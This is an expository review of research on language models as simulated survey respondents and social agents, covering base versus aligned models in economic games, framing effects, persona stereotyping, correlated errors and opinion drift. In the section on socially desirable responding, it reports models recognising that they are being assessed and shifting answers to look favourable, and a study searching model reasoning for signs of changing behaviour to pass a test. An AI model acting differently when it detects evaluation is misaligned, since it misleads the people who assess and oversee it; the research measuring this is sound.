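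The advantage also reversed within the multi-round games. In the first round, aligned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round onwards, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Of the first-round results, only bargaining is clear, since the other two margins are small enough to be chance. But even ties in the first round would differ greatly from the later results.

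Shapira and colleagues attribute both sets of results to normative bias. They argue that alignment training moves predictions towards normative behaviour, which makes them more accurate when people behave that way and less accurate when they don't. For the one-shot games, they used the equilibrium as the measure of normative behaviour. Aligned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with it, compared with 0.28 for base models.

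In this explanation, "normative" has both of the senses described above. For the multi-round games, it means the fair and cooperative behaviour that raters like. For the one-shot games, it means equilibrium play, which in a prisoner's dilemma is defecting. Unless it is clear in advance which standard will apply, the explanation could account for an error in either direction.

People's choices in the one-shot games correlated more strongly with the equilibrium (0.62) than the aligned models' did (0.41), so by this measure the aligned models were not unrealistically rational. They may have predicted better because alignment training had made them better at working out unfamiliar payoff tables.

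Memorised textbook games could also explain part of the reversal. The one-shot games come from an existing dataset with computer-generated payoffs, so most of the exact numbers are probably not in any textbook, but a model could still recognise the games' structure. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment training reinforces textbook answers to familiar games, and that people may also play closer to theory when they have no earlier moves to react to. Their experiments don't separate these two explanations.

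Recall alone can't explain the difference, because the two models in a pair mostly share their initial training. For recall to contribute, the aligned model would have to make more use of the same knowledge. This is possible, since instruction tuning rewards a model for treating a problem as something to solve.

The results for individual game types offer little support for this explanation. If familiarity were the main cause, aligned models should have had their largest advantage in the most famous games. Their largest advantage was 6.9 to 1 in concord, which few people have heard of, compared with 4.1 to 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and only 2.1 to 1 in chicken, both textbook games. Familiarity also doesn't easily explain the first-round results, because the game is the same in the second round. However, a first-round prompt is shorter and more like a single question, so aligned models may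 be worse at using a long history.

### Why aligned models do better on SimBench

Hu and colleagues' SimBench tests how well models predict the answers of whole groups. Most aligned models with more than 10 billion parameters scored higher on it than their base versions. This study and the one on multi-round games set different tasks and measured success differently, so their results may not conflict, even though they seem to.

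| | SimBench | Multi-round games |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A single question | A decision after earlier moves |
| Human data | Share of a group choosing each option | One person's decision |
| How base models answer | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| How aligned models answer | Stated percentages | Token probabilities |
| Score | Distance between distributions | Correlation |

Most of the conflict between the two studies comes from their different tasks. Every SimBench question stands alone, with no earlier moves by an opponent to react to, and one of its datasets consists of risky choices much like the other study's lotteries. Aligned models also predicted better in that study's one-shot games and lotteries, so the two studies agree where their tasks are similar.

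How the answers were read out could explain some of the remaining difference. Asking for percentages greatly improved aligned models' scores on SimBench, so they might also have done better in the multi-round games if the prompt had asked what percentage of people would accept an offer. But this can't explain all of it, because aligned models did better than base models in the one-shot games and lotteries, where answers were also read from token probabilities.

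SimBench's score and correlation also treat overconfidence differently. Suppose 40% of people accept one offer and 60% accept another, and a model predicts 5% and 95%. The model has ranked the offers correctly, so its correlation with the two human rates is perfect. On SimBench's measure, each prediction is 0.35 away from the human split, while a guess of 50% would be 0.10 away. Such overconfidence would lower an aligned model's SimBench score without affecting its correlation. Narrowing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the aligned models' losses in the multi-round games.

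The findings on model size are harder to reconcile. On SimBench, alignment training helped larger models more than smaller ones, but in the multi-round games, the base models' advantage grew with size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation rose from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. If aligned models had difficulty only with reading long prompts, larger ones should have had less difficulty. This indirectly supports an explanation based on how people respond to one another. A direct test would give the same models the same game histories and read out their answers in both ways.

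A researcher predicting answers to isolated questions therefore has reason to use a large aligned model and ask it for percentages. A base model is the better choice for predicting the next move in a long negotiation, at least among the open-weight models tested so far. Shapira and colleagues could not test closed models because their developers don't release the base versions.

### How cues change the choice

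The same aligned model can switch between cooperative and textbook behaviour when a game is presented differently. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, had GPT-5.1 write 1,535 high-stakes scenarios with the structure of six standard games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. The standard version describes the consequences in words, a second adds the payoffs as numbers, and a third gives only the numbers.

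The researchers measured how often two copies of a model reached an equilibrium and how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. They compared the first two versions for the prisoner's dilemma and for chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve, but both lose most if neither does. Across 14 models, adding the numbers raised the share of equilibrium outcomes by 7.7 percentage points and cut the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 10.6 points. The two changes can differ because some outcomes are neither. If only one player defects in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the result is not an equilibrium, and the total payoff is lower than if both had cooperated.

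Models varied widely around the average. The share of welfare-maximising outcomes fell by 15 to 30 percentage points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. It hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Given only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, without the story, models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time on average.

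One interpretation is that a table of numbers makes the scenario look like a textbook exercise, while a story about weapons or medical errors brings out the cooperative behaviour that alignment training rewards. The model's answer would then depend on which prior the presentation triggers. But the versions also differ in content. The table gives the exact gain from defecting, which the story leaves vague, and only the story includes harm to third parties. A player who cared about that harm would have good reason to choose differently between the two versions.

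Numerical payoffs don't make every model selfish, either. The small models that Gao and Raffo tested were shown the payoffs in every round and still mostly cooperated. Aligned models also differ greatly when no numbers are given. In story versions of the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus both cooperated in 98% of scenarios, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast both cooperated in 2%. A researcher's choice between these models would therefore largely determine the result of a simulation.

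The content of the story also affects how often models cooperate. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to write stories based on one set of prisoner's dilemma payoffs, varying the topic, the relationship between the players and whether the world was real or imaginary. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of stories, with neutral acquaintances in 61% and with enemies in 44%. When the story was about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time in the real world, but this dropped to 37% in an imaginary one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 showed similar drops.

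In some answers, the models identified the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but their choices varied just as much between contexts. Identifying a game therefore doesn't always lead a model to the textbook solution. People also cooperate more or less depending on how an experimenter describes a game, so sensitivity to context is not a flaw in itself. Because neither study had people play its scenarios, it is unclear whether the models react too strongly to context. The stories about allies may also have implied different stakes from those about enemies, although the intended payoffs were the same.

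### Answers that make a good impression

People who know they are being assessed tend to present themselves favourably, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do the same when they can infer from the questions that they are being assessed. They used a standard 100-item personality questionnaire, which measures extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

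Researchers varied how many personality questionnaire items a model saw at once, starting a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 answered 20 items together instead of one at a time, its scores rose on the four traits that people generally admire, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations. Between one item and ten, the change was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 but only 0.18 for Llama 2.

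GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality questionnaire from five random items more than 90% of the time. Recognition may have caused the change in their answers, but answering many items together could also have caused it, because a model may keep later answers consistent with earlier ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers told GPT-4 about the questionnaire and gave it a single item. The change was about as large as when it saw five items without being told, which supports recognition as the cause.

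Rewording the items or changing their order made little difference, so the bias doesn't depend on memorised wording. Reversing the items, so that agreement indicated less of a trait, cut the bias roughly in half, so a tendency to agree with any statement can explain only part of it. The study did not compare base and aligned models. Both Llama models were aligned, so alignment training alone doesn't determine the size of the bias.

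*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 personas with known personality profiles, answering once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression. When the models rated one statement at a time, the instructions to make a good impression shifted all nine models' answers significantly in the desirable direction on all five traits, compared with the instructions to be honest.

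The researchers then paired the same 60 statements so that the two in each pair were about equally flattering, and asked which one described the persona better. Only 4 of the 45 changes remained significant. The paired version recovered the personas' intended profiles somewhat less well, though it also collected half as many answers. These results show that newer models can shift their scores on request by about as much as people do when asked to fake a good impression, but not whether the models do so spontaneously, as GPT-4 did.

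Researchers can look for such inferences in a model's written reasoning, but this may miss many. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. It found such signs in only 0.34% of cases. The models in the questionnaire studies returned only numbers, so their changes in behaviour would have left no written trace.

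Socially desirable responding may also explain some of the worst results on SimBench. Hu and colleagues found that even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others for personal gain. Many people admit to such attitudes in an anonymous survey, and a model that always gives the respectable answer will mispredict their responses. The models did similarly badly on questions about belief in conspiracy theories, and Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes it harder to simulate views that conflict with accepted norms.

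But the models also failed to predict how funny people find jokes, where no answer is more respectable than another. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, far above its overall score of 34.55, so an aligned model can sometimes predict unpopular attitudes well. All five models in this comparison were aligned, and only testing their base versions could show how much of the failure comes from alignment training.

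## How simulated people become stereotypes of their groups

Many simulations give each participant a nationality, party, gender or age. A researcher who asks a model to answer as a blind person wants the answers blind people give, but the model has learned what text tends to contain when it mentions blindness. Blind people write about taxes and football without mentioning their sight, so most of their writing gives a model no sign that the author is blind. Much of the text that does mention blindness is about blind people, and sighted people wrote a good deal of it.

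*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) makes this argument. In one of its examples, a model playing a person with impaired vision began its answer about immigration by saying that it might be unable to see the US–Mexican border.

Researchers can sometimes trace such associations to particular documents. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) examined what OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model gave more answers with memorised items for cultures that appeared often in the data, and none for some rare cultures. It also favoured extremely common items whatever the culture.

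Alignment training then changes how the model responds to a group label. It can make the simulated answers milder by removing hostile or crude ones, or more uniform by making the most typical answer nearly certain.

### Four errors

The simulated group's average answer may be wrong. In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) gave open models political personas and had them fill in a questionnaire about moral values many times. The models' answers correlated only weakly with human data, and conservative personas matched real conservatives especially badly.

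Simulated members of a group may also agree with one another too much. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4 answered 100 times as a member of one group, it typically used only three of the five points on a scale.

Language models may exaggerate the differences between groups. Political views account for about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers about gender roles, but they accounted for 60% to 69% of it in the models that Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested in *When Synthetic Users Fail*.

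Finally, the model may mostly ignore the persona and revert to its default view. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025), most models given only a user's political leaning wrote less partisan replies for Republicans than the real users had.

Too much agreement within groups can by itself exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose 60% of one party's voters support a policy and 40% of the other's do, a gap of 20 points. If alignment training makes every persona give its group's majority answer, the gap grows to 100 points, even though the model identifies both majorities correctly. If the real figures were 80% and 60%, every persona in both groups would answer yes and the gap would vanish. This helps explain why some researchers report that models flatten groups and others report that models caricature them.

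### Measuring the errors in survey answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared whole distributions of answers. For a question with N ordered answers, they scored the match between two distributions as

1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, with the answers numbered from 1 to N. A perfect match scores 1. Suppose everyone in a group chooses "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always chooses the next answer, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and a model that always chooses "not at all" scores 0. Measured by total variation distance, both models would be equally wrong.

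A model can score well on such a measure without being able to tell groups apart. *Population Fidelity* (2026) tested a prediction that gives every group the same central answer. This prediction scored between 0.82 and 0.94 out of 1 for accuracy within demographic categories, and models beat it in only 157 of 4,440 comparisons.

A good overall score can also hide a badly simulated group. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a simulator trained on survey data reached an agreement score of 0.85 for the whole sample but only 0.40 for conservatives. The sample included few conservatives, so the paper calls the gap suggestive.

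Chen and colleagues measured how strongly group membership predicts an answer:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

η² ranges from 0, where knowing the group doesn't help to predict the answer, to 1, where the group determines the answer. Because the total variance includes variance within groups, η² rises when groups move apart and also when their members become more alike. Suppose two equally large groups average 2.8 and 3.2 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The variance between groups is 0.04 and the variance within them is 1, so η² is about 4%. If the standard deviation fell to 0.2, η² would rise to 50% without any change in the averages. Researchers therefore have to check the averages and the variance within groups separately.

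The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. The gap between the average answers of the groups most and least likely to give a high answer was also two to four times as large in the models as among real people. A campaign using the simulation to find its most sympathetic group would have chosen the wrong one in at least half the cases.

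Both measures tend to be too high in small samples. Each model answered for only about 100 people per question, while the human figures came from the full surveys. With seven groups and 100 answers, η² would average about 6% even if the groups didn't differ. This effect can't produce a figure of 67%, but it may explain part of the median excess on the US questions, which was about 3 to 10 percentage points.

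When Chen and colleagues asked the same models for percentages, the models reproduced the overall distribution of US answers well. But none predicted an individual's answer better than a table listing the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On questions about values in 63 countries, the table was right 39% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 25% of the time when they gave single answers.

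### CoMPosT, a test for caricature

Free-text answers need a different measure. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a portrait that sets its subject apart from other people and exaggerates that subject's distinctive traits. Its test checks for both conditions and requires no human answers.

In the first step, the model writes 100 texts on a topic as the persona and 100 as an unspecified "person". The researchers train a classifier on 80% of the texts to tell the two sets apart, then test it on the rest. If the classifier does no better than chance, the persona has made no detectable difference, so the texts can't be caricatures.

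In the second step, the model also writes as the persona without any topic. The researchers find the words that distinguish these texts from the unspecified person's texts on the topic. They convert both sets of words into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and use the difference between the two averages as an axis running from the topic to the persona. The exaggeration score is

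E = (s_both − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s is the average similarity of a set of texts to this axis. The subscript "both" means the persona writing about the topic, "topic" means the unspecified person writing about it, and "persona" means the persona writing without a topic. A score of 0 means that the persona's texts are as close to the topic as the unspecified person's, and a score of 1 means that they are as much about the group's identity as texts written without a topic.

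Cheng and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4. In simulated interviews, the classifier's average accuracy was above 95% for every persona. In simulated forum posts, the most exaggerated personas were nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people, and the least exaggerated were men and women. Simulated nonbinary people, for instance, wrote mainly about their identity when the topic was computers and electronics. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific questions.

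A portrait can score low and still be stereotyped. Simulated women scored low, yet when given no topic they wrote about things like a new vacuum cleaner that made cleaning easier. The score didn't reflect this stereotype because the texts used for comparison contained it too. The test also uses no human data, so it can't show whether real members of a group would have mentioned their identity just as often.

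### Opinions in early models

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine early OpenAI and AI21 Labs models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center poll questions with those of 60 US demographic groups. Without a persona, every model answered less like the general population than any of the 60 groups did. Base models answered most like people with moderate views and lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback answered most like liberal, educated and well-off people. The raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper partly fit that second profile, as most were young and university-educated, but OpenAI may have used different raters for these models.

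The feedback-trained model text-davinci-003 shifted towards liberals but represented them less well than the base model davinci did. Davinci scored 0.77 with both liberals and very conservative people, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. Text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, such as approval of President Biden, which matched the most common view among liberals but left out their disagreements. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a later base model.

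The researchers then described 22 groups to the models in three different ways and used whichever description worked best for each of 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group they were meant to represent. The improvement was usually about the same for every group, so the groups that a model represented worst by default were still the worst represented.

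### Members' own answers and outsiders' imitations

Wang and colleagues tested whether models describe groups the way outsiders do. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model, also gave 100 answers for each identity.

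The researchers compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity. For each identity, they made 24 comparisons on what life is like for such a person in the United States, and 48 on two political questions. The table shows in how many comparisons the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers.

| Persona | Life in the US (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
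|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

The six measures use the same answers, so the counts overstate the independent evidence. The pattern also depended on the task and did not appear when the models judged whether messages were offensive.

The result for White people supports the explanation based on training text. White Americans seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that does mention it comes from other people. A test with names also supports this explanation, because text often carries its author's name. When the prompt gave a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants, with some exceptions. Names helped less for White men and women. Names may also produce less stereotyping because they are weaker cues than explicit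 labels.

All four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. Simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while one real participant described using both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made it produce nonsense, and its opinions were still less varied than people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute this uniformity to ordinary text training, which they argue rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This part of their argument is weak, because such training encourages a model to cover every common answer. Their evidence includes one model that was still too uniform after its developers had removed moralising answers from its instruction data. But instruction tuning can narrow answers even without such examples, so this model can't stand in for a base model.

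### Exaggerated social media users

Nudo and colleagues compared simulated people with the individuals they were supposed to represent. They chose 1,186 users who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. They then had six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek reply to posts that these users had answered. In one condition, the model received only a score for the user's political leaning. In the other, it received the user's name, profile and 30 past posts, but not the score. A classifier then labelled each reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

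The share of DeepSeek's replies for Republican users that were pro-Republican rose from about 45% with only the score to 95% with the past posts. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The additional information replaced a lean towards neutrality with exaggerated partisanship. The larger Gemini model was an exception and came closest to the real users' political behaviour when it had their past posts.

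The models also exaggerated the users' style. About 13% of real replies contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, but Mistral used them in over 49% of its replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. About 5% of real replies were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others away. Google's models exceeded that rate when they had seen past posts, though all six models had low toxicity rates when they had only the score.

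Nudo and colleagues blame training on text, which they believe gives extra weight to slogans and other partisan signals. They did not test base models, so the study can't separate this cause from alignment training. The prompt may also have contributed. Its sample of past posts came from a collection about the election, so someone who usually posted about other subjects would have looked like a partisan who posted about nothing else. The instructions asked for a reply of no more than 100 characters that fitted the user's profile, which left little room for anything except the user's most obvious traits.

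### Values that never appeared

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether simulated people express the values they were given. They based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each persona had demographic details and a high, medium or low position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing survival and security to valuing self-expression.

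Pairs of personas then discussed topics such as unemployment benefits and farm prices in nearly 3,900 conversations. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the personas' values from what they wrote. A strict standard required a clear expression of the assigned values, while a lenient one also accepted a balanced position.

| Model | Showed assigned values at first, strict | Showed assigned values at first, lenient | Values changed later, strict |
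|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% |

Even by the lenient standard, nearly half of the GPT-4o personas failed to show their assigned values in the first two conversations, as did more than half of the others. Few personas changed much afterwards, so a researcher who looked only for changes during the simulation would have missed most of these failures. Personas instructed to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of failing, perhaps because arguing well made it harder to stay in character.

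The judge's agreement with human raters was only 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers treat their percentages as approximate. But measurement error alone would not easily explain how much the results improved when the demographic details were removed. In a smaller test without them, strict success rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, though only to 39% for Gemma. Nationality, religion and similar details may have led the models to use a stereotype that conflicted with the assigned values. The sample may also explain part of the gain. The smaller test used 82 personas spread evenly over the possible combinations of values, while about a fifth of the original personas were moderate on both scales, and the models had trouble portraying moderates.

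By the end of the simulation, the share of moderates had fallen from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13%, depending on the model. The share with traditional, survival-oriented values had risen from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%. The shift towards survival values also appeared without demographic details, so group labels can't be its only cause. The topics may have encouraged it, since almost anyone discussing unemployment benefits will talk about security. The result is also evidence that aligned models don't always revert to liberal Western values.

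### Separating training text from alignment training

Giving the same persona to a base model and its aligned version provides the most direct evidence of which stage of training caused an error. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emulate or Estimate?* with three pairs of open models, Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Olmo 3. The models answered 59 survey questions about economic issues in their own words, as members of six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. Another model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options.

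The base models made groups too similar, with differences about 70% as large as in the human data, while the aligned models exaggerated the differences to about twice their size in the human data. The base models also better reproduced which groups were close to each other and which were far apart (correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the aligned models). Alignment training is therefore the likely source of the exaggeration in these models.

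The comparison has two weaknesses. The base models continued an interview, while the aligned models followed an instruction to play a participant, so the form of the prompt may have contributed to the difference between them. Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the distance between groups' answer distributions, and narrower distributions alone can increase that distance, as in the example of the two parties. The aligned models may therefore have exaggerated differences between groups without portraying any group in a more stereotyped way.

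Alignment training can also turn a slight association in the training text into a near-certain answer, so both contribute to the error. Li and colleagues traced answers to documents, a method that can show where an association came from but not why the model repeats it so consistently.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, 2024) studied personas with traits that rarely occur together, such as a liberal who favours higher military spending. Models were 9.7% less likely to follow these personas than more typical ones, and sometimes expressed the group's stereotypical view instead. This would be expected if the training text contains few such people. Models trained on human feedback followed personas better overall, especially for views associated with liberals and women, but expressed a narrower range of opinions.

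### Cases where personas improve accuracy

A persona can supply information that the model needs. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites the European Social Survey study, in which simulated national averages correlated with the real ones only when the prompt named the country, presumably because the model otherwise had little basis for distinguishing Swedes from Hungarians. Even then, the results varied considerably from question to question. Correlation also ignores scale, so a persona can put groups in the right order and still exaggerate the differences between them.

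Demographic details may add little accuracy when models simulate people from a single country. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two small open models on 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey. They asked each question with and without a persona based on a real respondent's age, education, religion and other details. Adding the persona changed the share of correct answers from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama 2 and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3. Random guessing scored 27.3%.

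These averages include some gains. Both models became more accurate about confidence in the United Nations. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 36.9% to 39.2% for unemployed people and from 38.7% to 40.8% for retired people. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 36.3% to 34.0% for people in the category "other Christian". The largest changes tended to occur in groups with few respondents, where chance has the most influence.

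## How shared biases change group outcomes

When every agent in a simulated population runs on the same model, errors in their individual answers tend to point in the same direction. These errors would do little harm if they cancelled out, as they partly do in a random sample of people, but adding agents doesn't remove them.

### What an extra agent is worth

Suppose a researcher averages n simulated answers to estimate a population average, and treats the gap between each answer and the true average as that answer's error. If the errors have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

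σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If σ is 10 points and 1,000 answers have independent errors, their average is typically off by 0.3 points. If ρ is 0.3, the average is typically off by 5.5 points, and the average of a million answers would still be off by about that much. The 1,000 answers are then equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, or about 3.3.

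Correlated errors are easy to miss because repeated answers to a single question scatter randomly around the model's typical answer. A researcher would calculate a small standard error from this scatter even if the typical answer were badly wrong. The researcher can detect the shared error only by comparing the model's answers to many questions with the correct answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) made this comparison in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated roughly. The errors in two answers from the same model had a median correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas it would have reduced the error by 74% to 79% if the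 answers had not shared an error on each question. The models were estimating facts, so these figures may not apply to simulated people.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's accuracy on surveys as a number of human respondents. A model is worth 23 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 23 people. On a question that splits people 60–40, such a sample is typically off by about 10 percentage points. The study tested 16 models on 961 survey questions, and the best, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents. If the models' errors had been unrelated, all 16 together would have been worth 207, but the best combination was worth 25. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the best model was worth 49 respondents and the combination 50.

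Mixing models therefore helps less than it might seem, and agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear effect of model family, but the errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.59 in their data.

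### Agreement without accuracy

Interaction can hide a shared error by removing disagreement that might have led the researcher to suspect it. Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents in teams of five read one another's estimates and revise their own twice. The spread of estimates within a team fell by 93%, but the agents' shared error barely changed.

In a second set of experiments, some agents revised their estimates after seeing only their own previous answer. They improved in accuracy about as much as agents who saw the others' answers, but their estimates moved further apart. Reading other agents' answers therefore produced the agreement without making the team more accurate. A software fault had shown some agents a misread number, but excluding the affected teams did not change these results.

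Simulated people also converge when they discuss their opinions. In an early experiment, *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and starting opinions, spread evenly from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet about a claim and another read it and reacted. All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a government conspiracy, had a well-established answer.

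When the claim was false, the average opinion fell from 0 to −1.33 and the standard deviation from 1.49 to 0.60. Even ten agents who all began by strongly believing that global warming was a hoax ended at an average of −1.3. Opinions moved less towards the truth when the claim was true. Ten agents who began by strongly denying that global warming is real moved only from −2 to an average of −1.2.

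Persuasion can't fully explain why agents drifted towards the accurate answer, because agents who never interacted also did so when asked repeatedly. Chuang and colleagues could keep opinions divided by instructing agents to believe only information that supported their existing views. But that instruction largely prescribes the division, so the result does little to explain why real communities stay divided.

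### Changing the model's political view

Agents may reach an accurate consensus because they found the better argument. Political debates are a better test of the model's influence because they often depend on values. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. To measure the model's default view, they added a third participant whose only instruction was "You are an American". Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The agents never saw these ratings, so the ratings couldn't influence the discussion.

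In debates run on GPT-3.5, the default agent's rating stayed nearly constant, and the partisan agents moved towards it. The default agent was closer to the Democratic position on every topic except illegal immigration, so the Republican agents moved much further. The partisan agents drifted the same way without the default agent. Pairs of Republican agents also became more moderate as they talked. In a study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England, by contrast, discussion among like-minded people increased polarisation.

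Partisans might compromise for other reasons, so these observations alone don't establish that the model's default view caused the drift. To test this, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed that view. They wrote ten questions about politics and had a model generate 90 more. An agent with a Republican persona answered each question 20 times, which gave 2,000 training examples. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to predict the text of these answers, and then repeated the debates with the original personas, topics and format.

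After this training, all the agents, including the Democrats, rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious than before. Training on a Democratic persona's answers had the opposite effect. Because the agents' instructions stayed the same, the change in the model must have caused the change in the debates. The two versions also shifted in opposite directions, so it is unlikely that additional training would have had this effect regardless of its content.

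This experiment is the closest thing to a causal test in the literature on simulated groups, but the training changed more than a single opinion. Stronger versions shifted the default view further but also lowered the model's scores on general knowledge tests, so some agents may have become worse at playing their roles. The experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-3.5's original view came from its training text or from alignment training. It used two or three agents at a time and models that are now old.

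### How the starting opinions lose their influence

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured the pull of the default view in larger groups. They simulated networks of 30 agents running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, which exchanged posts about climate change, vaccines and gun control. Another program scored each post from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers then fitted standard equations for human opinion change to the scores. In a simple version, an agent's next opinion is

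z(t + 1) = λ₁ × (average of own and neighbours' opinions) + λ₂ × z(0) + λ₃ × b

Here z(0) is the agent's starting opinion, b is an opinion towards which all agents drift, and the three weights add up to 1. Classical models of human groups leave out b. Including b reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04.

If λ₂ is zero and λ₃ is not, every agent's opinion eventually converges to b, regardless of the starting opinions or who talks to whom. The neighbours affect only how each opinion changes along the way and how quickly it converges. With the weights fitted to Llama 3.1 on gun control (λ₂ = 0.038, λ₃ = 0.289, b = 0.85), a group that began unanimously at −1 would end at about 0.63, whereas in the classical model without b it would stay at −1.

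In many of these experiments, an equation that ignored the neighbours predicted opinions about as well as the full one. But because b is a fitted number, it may also reflect the wording of the prompts or how the program scored the posts. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the simpler interpretation that b reflects the model's own bias. In most of the models tested, the strongest influence on opinion was a bias specific to the topic, and this bias largely matched the answer the model gave on its own.

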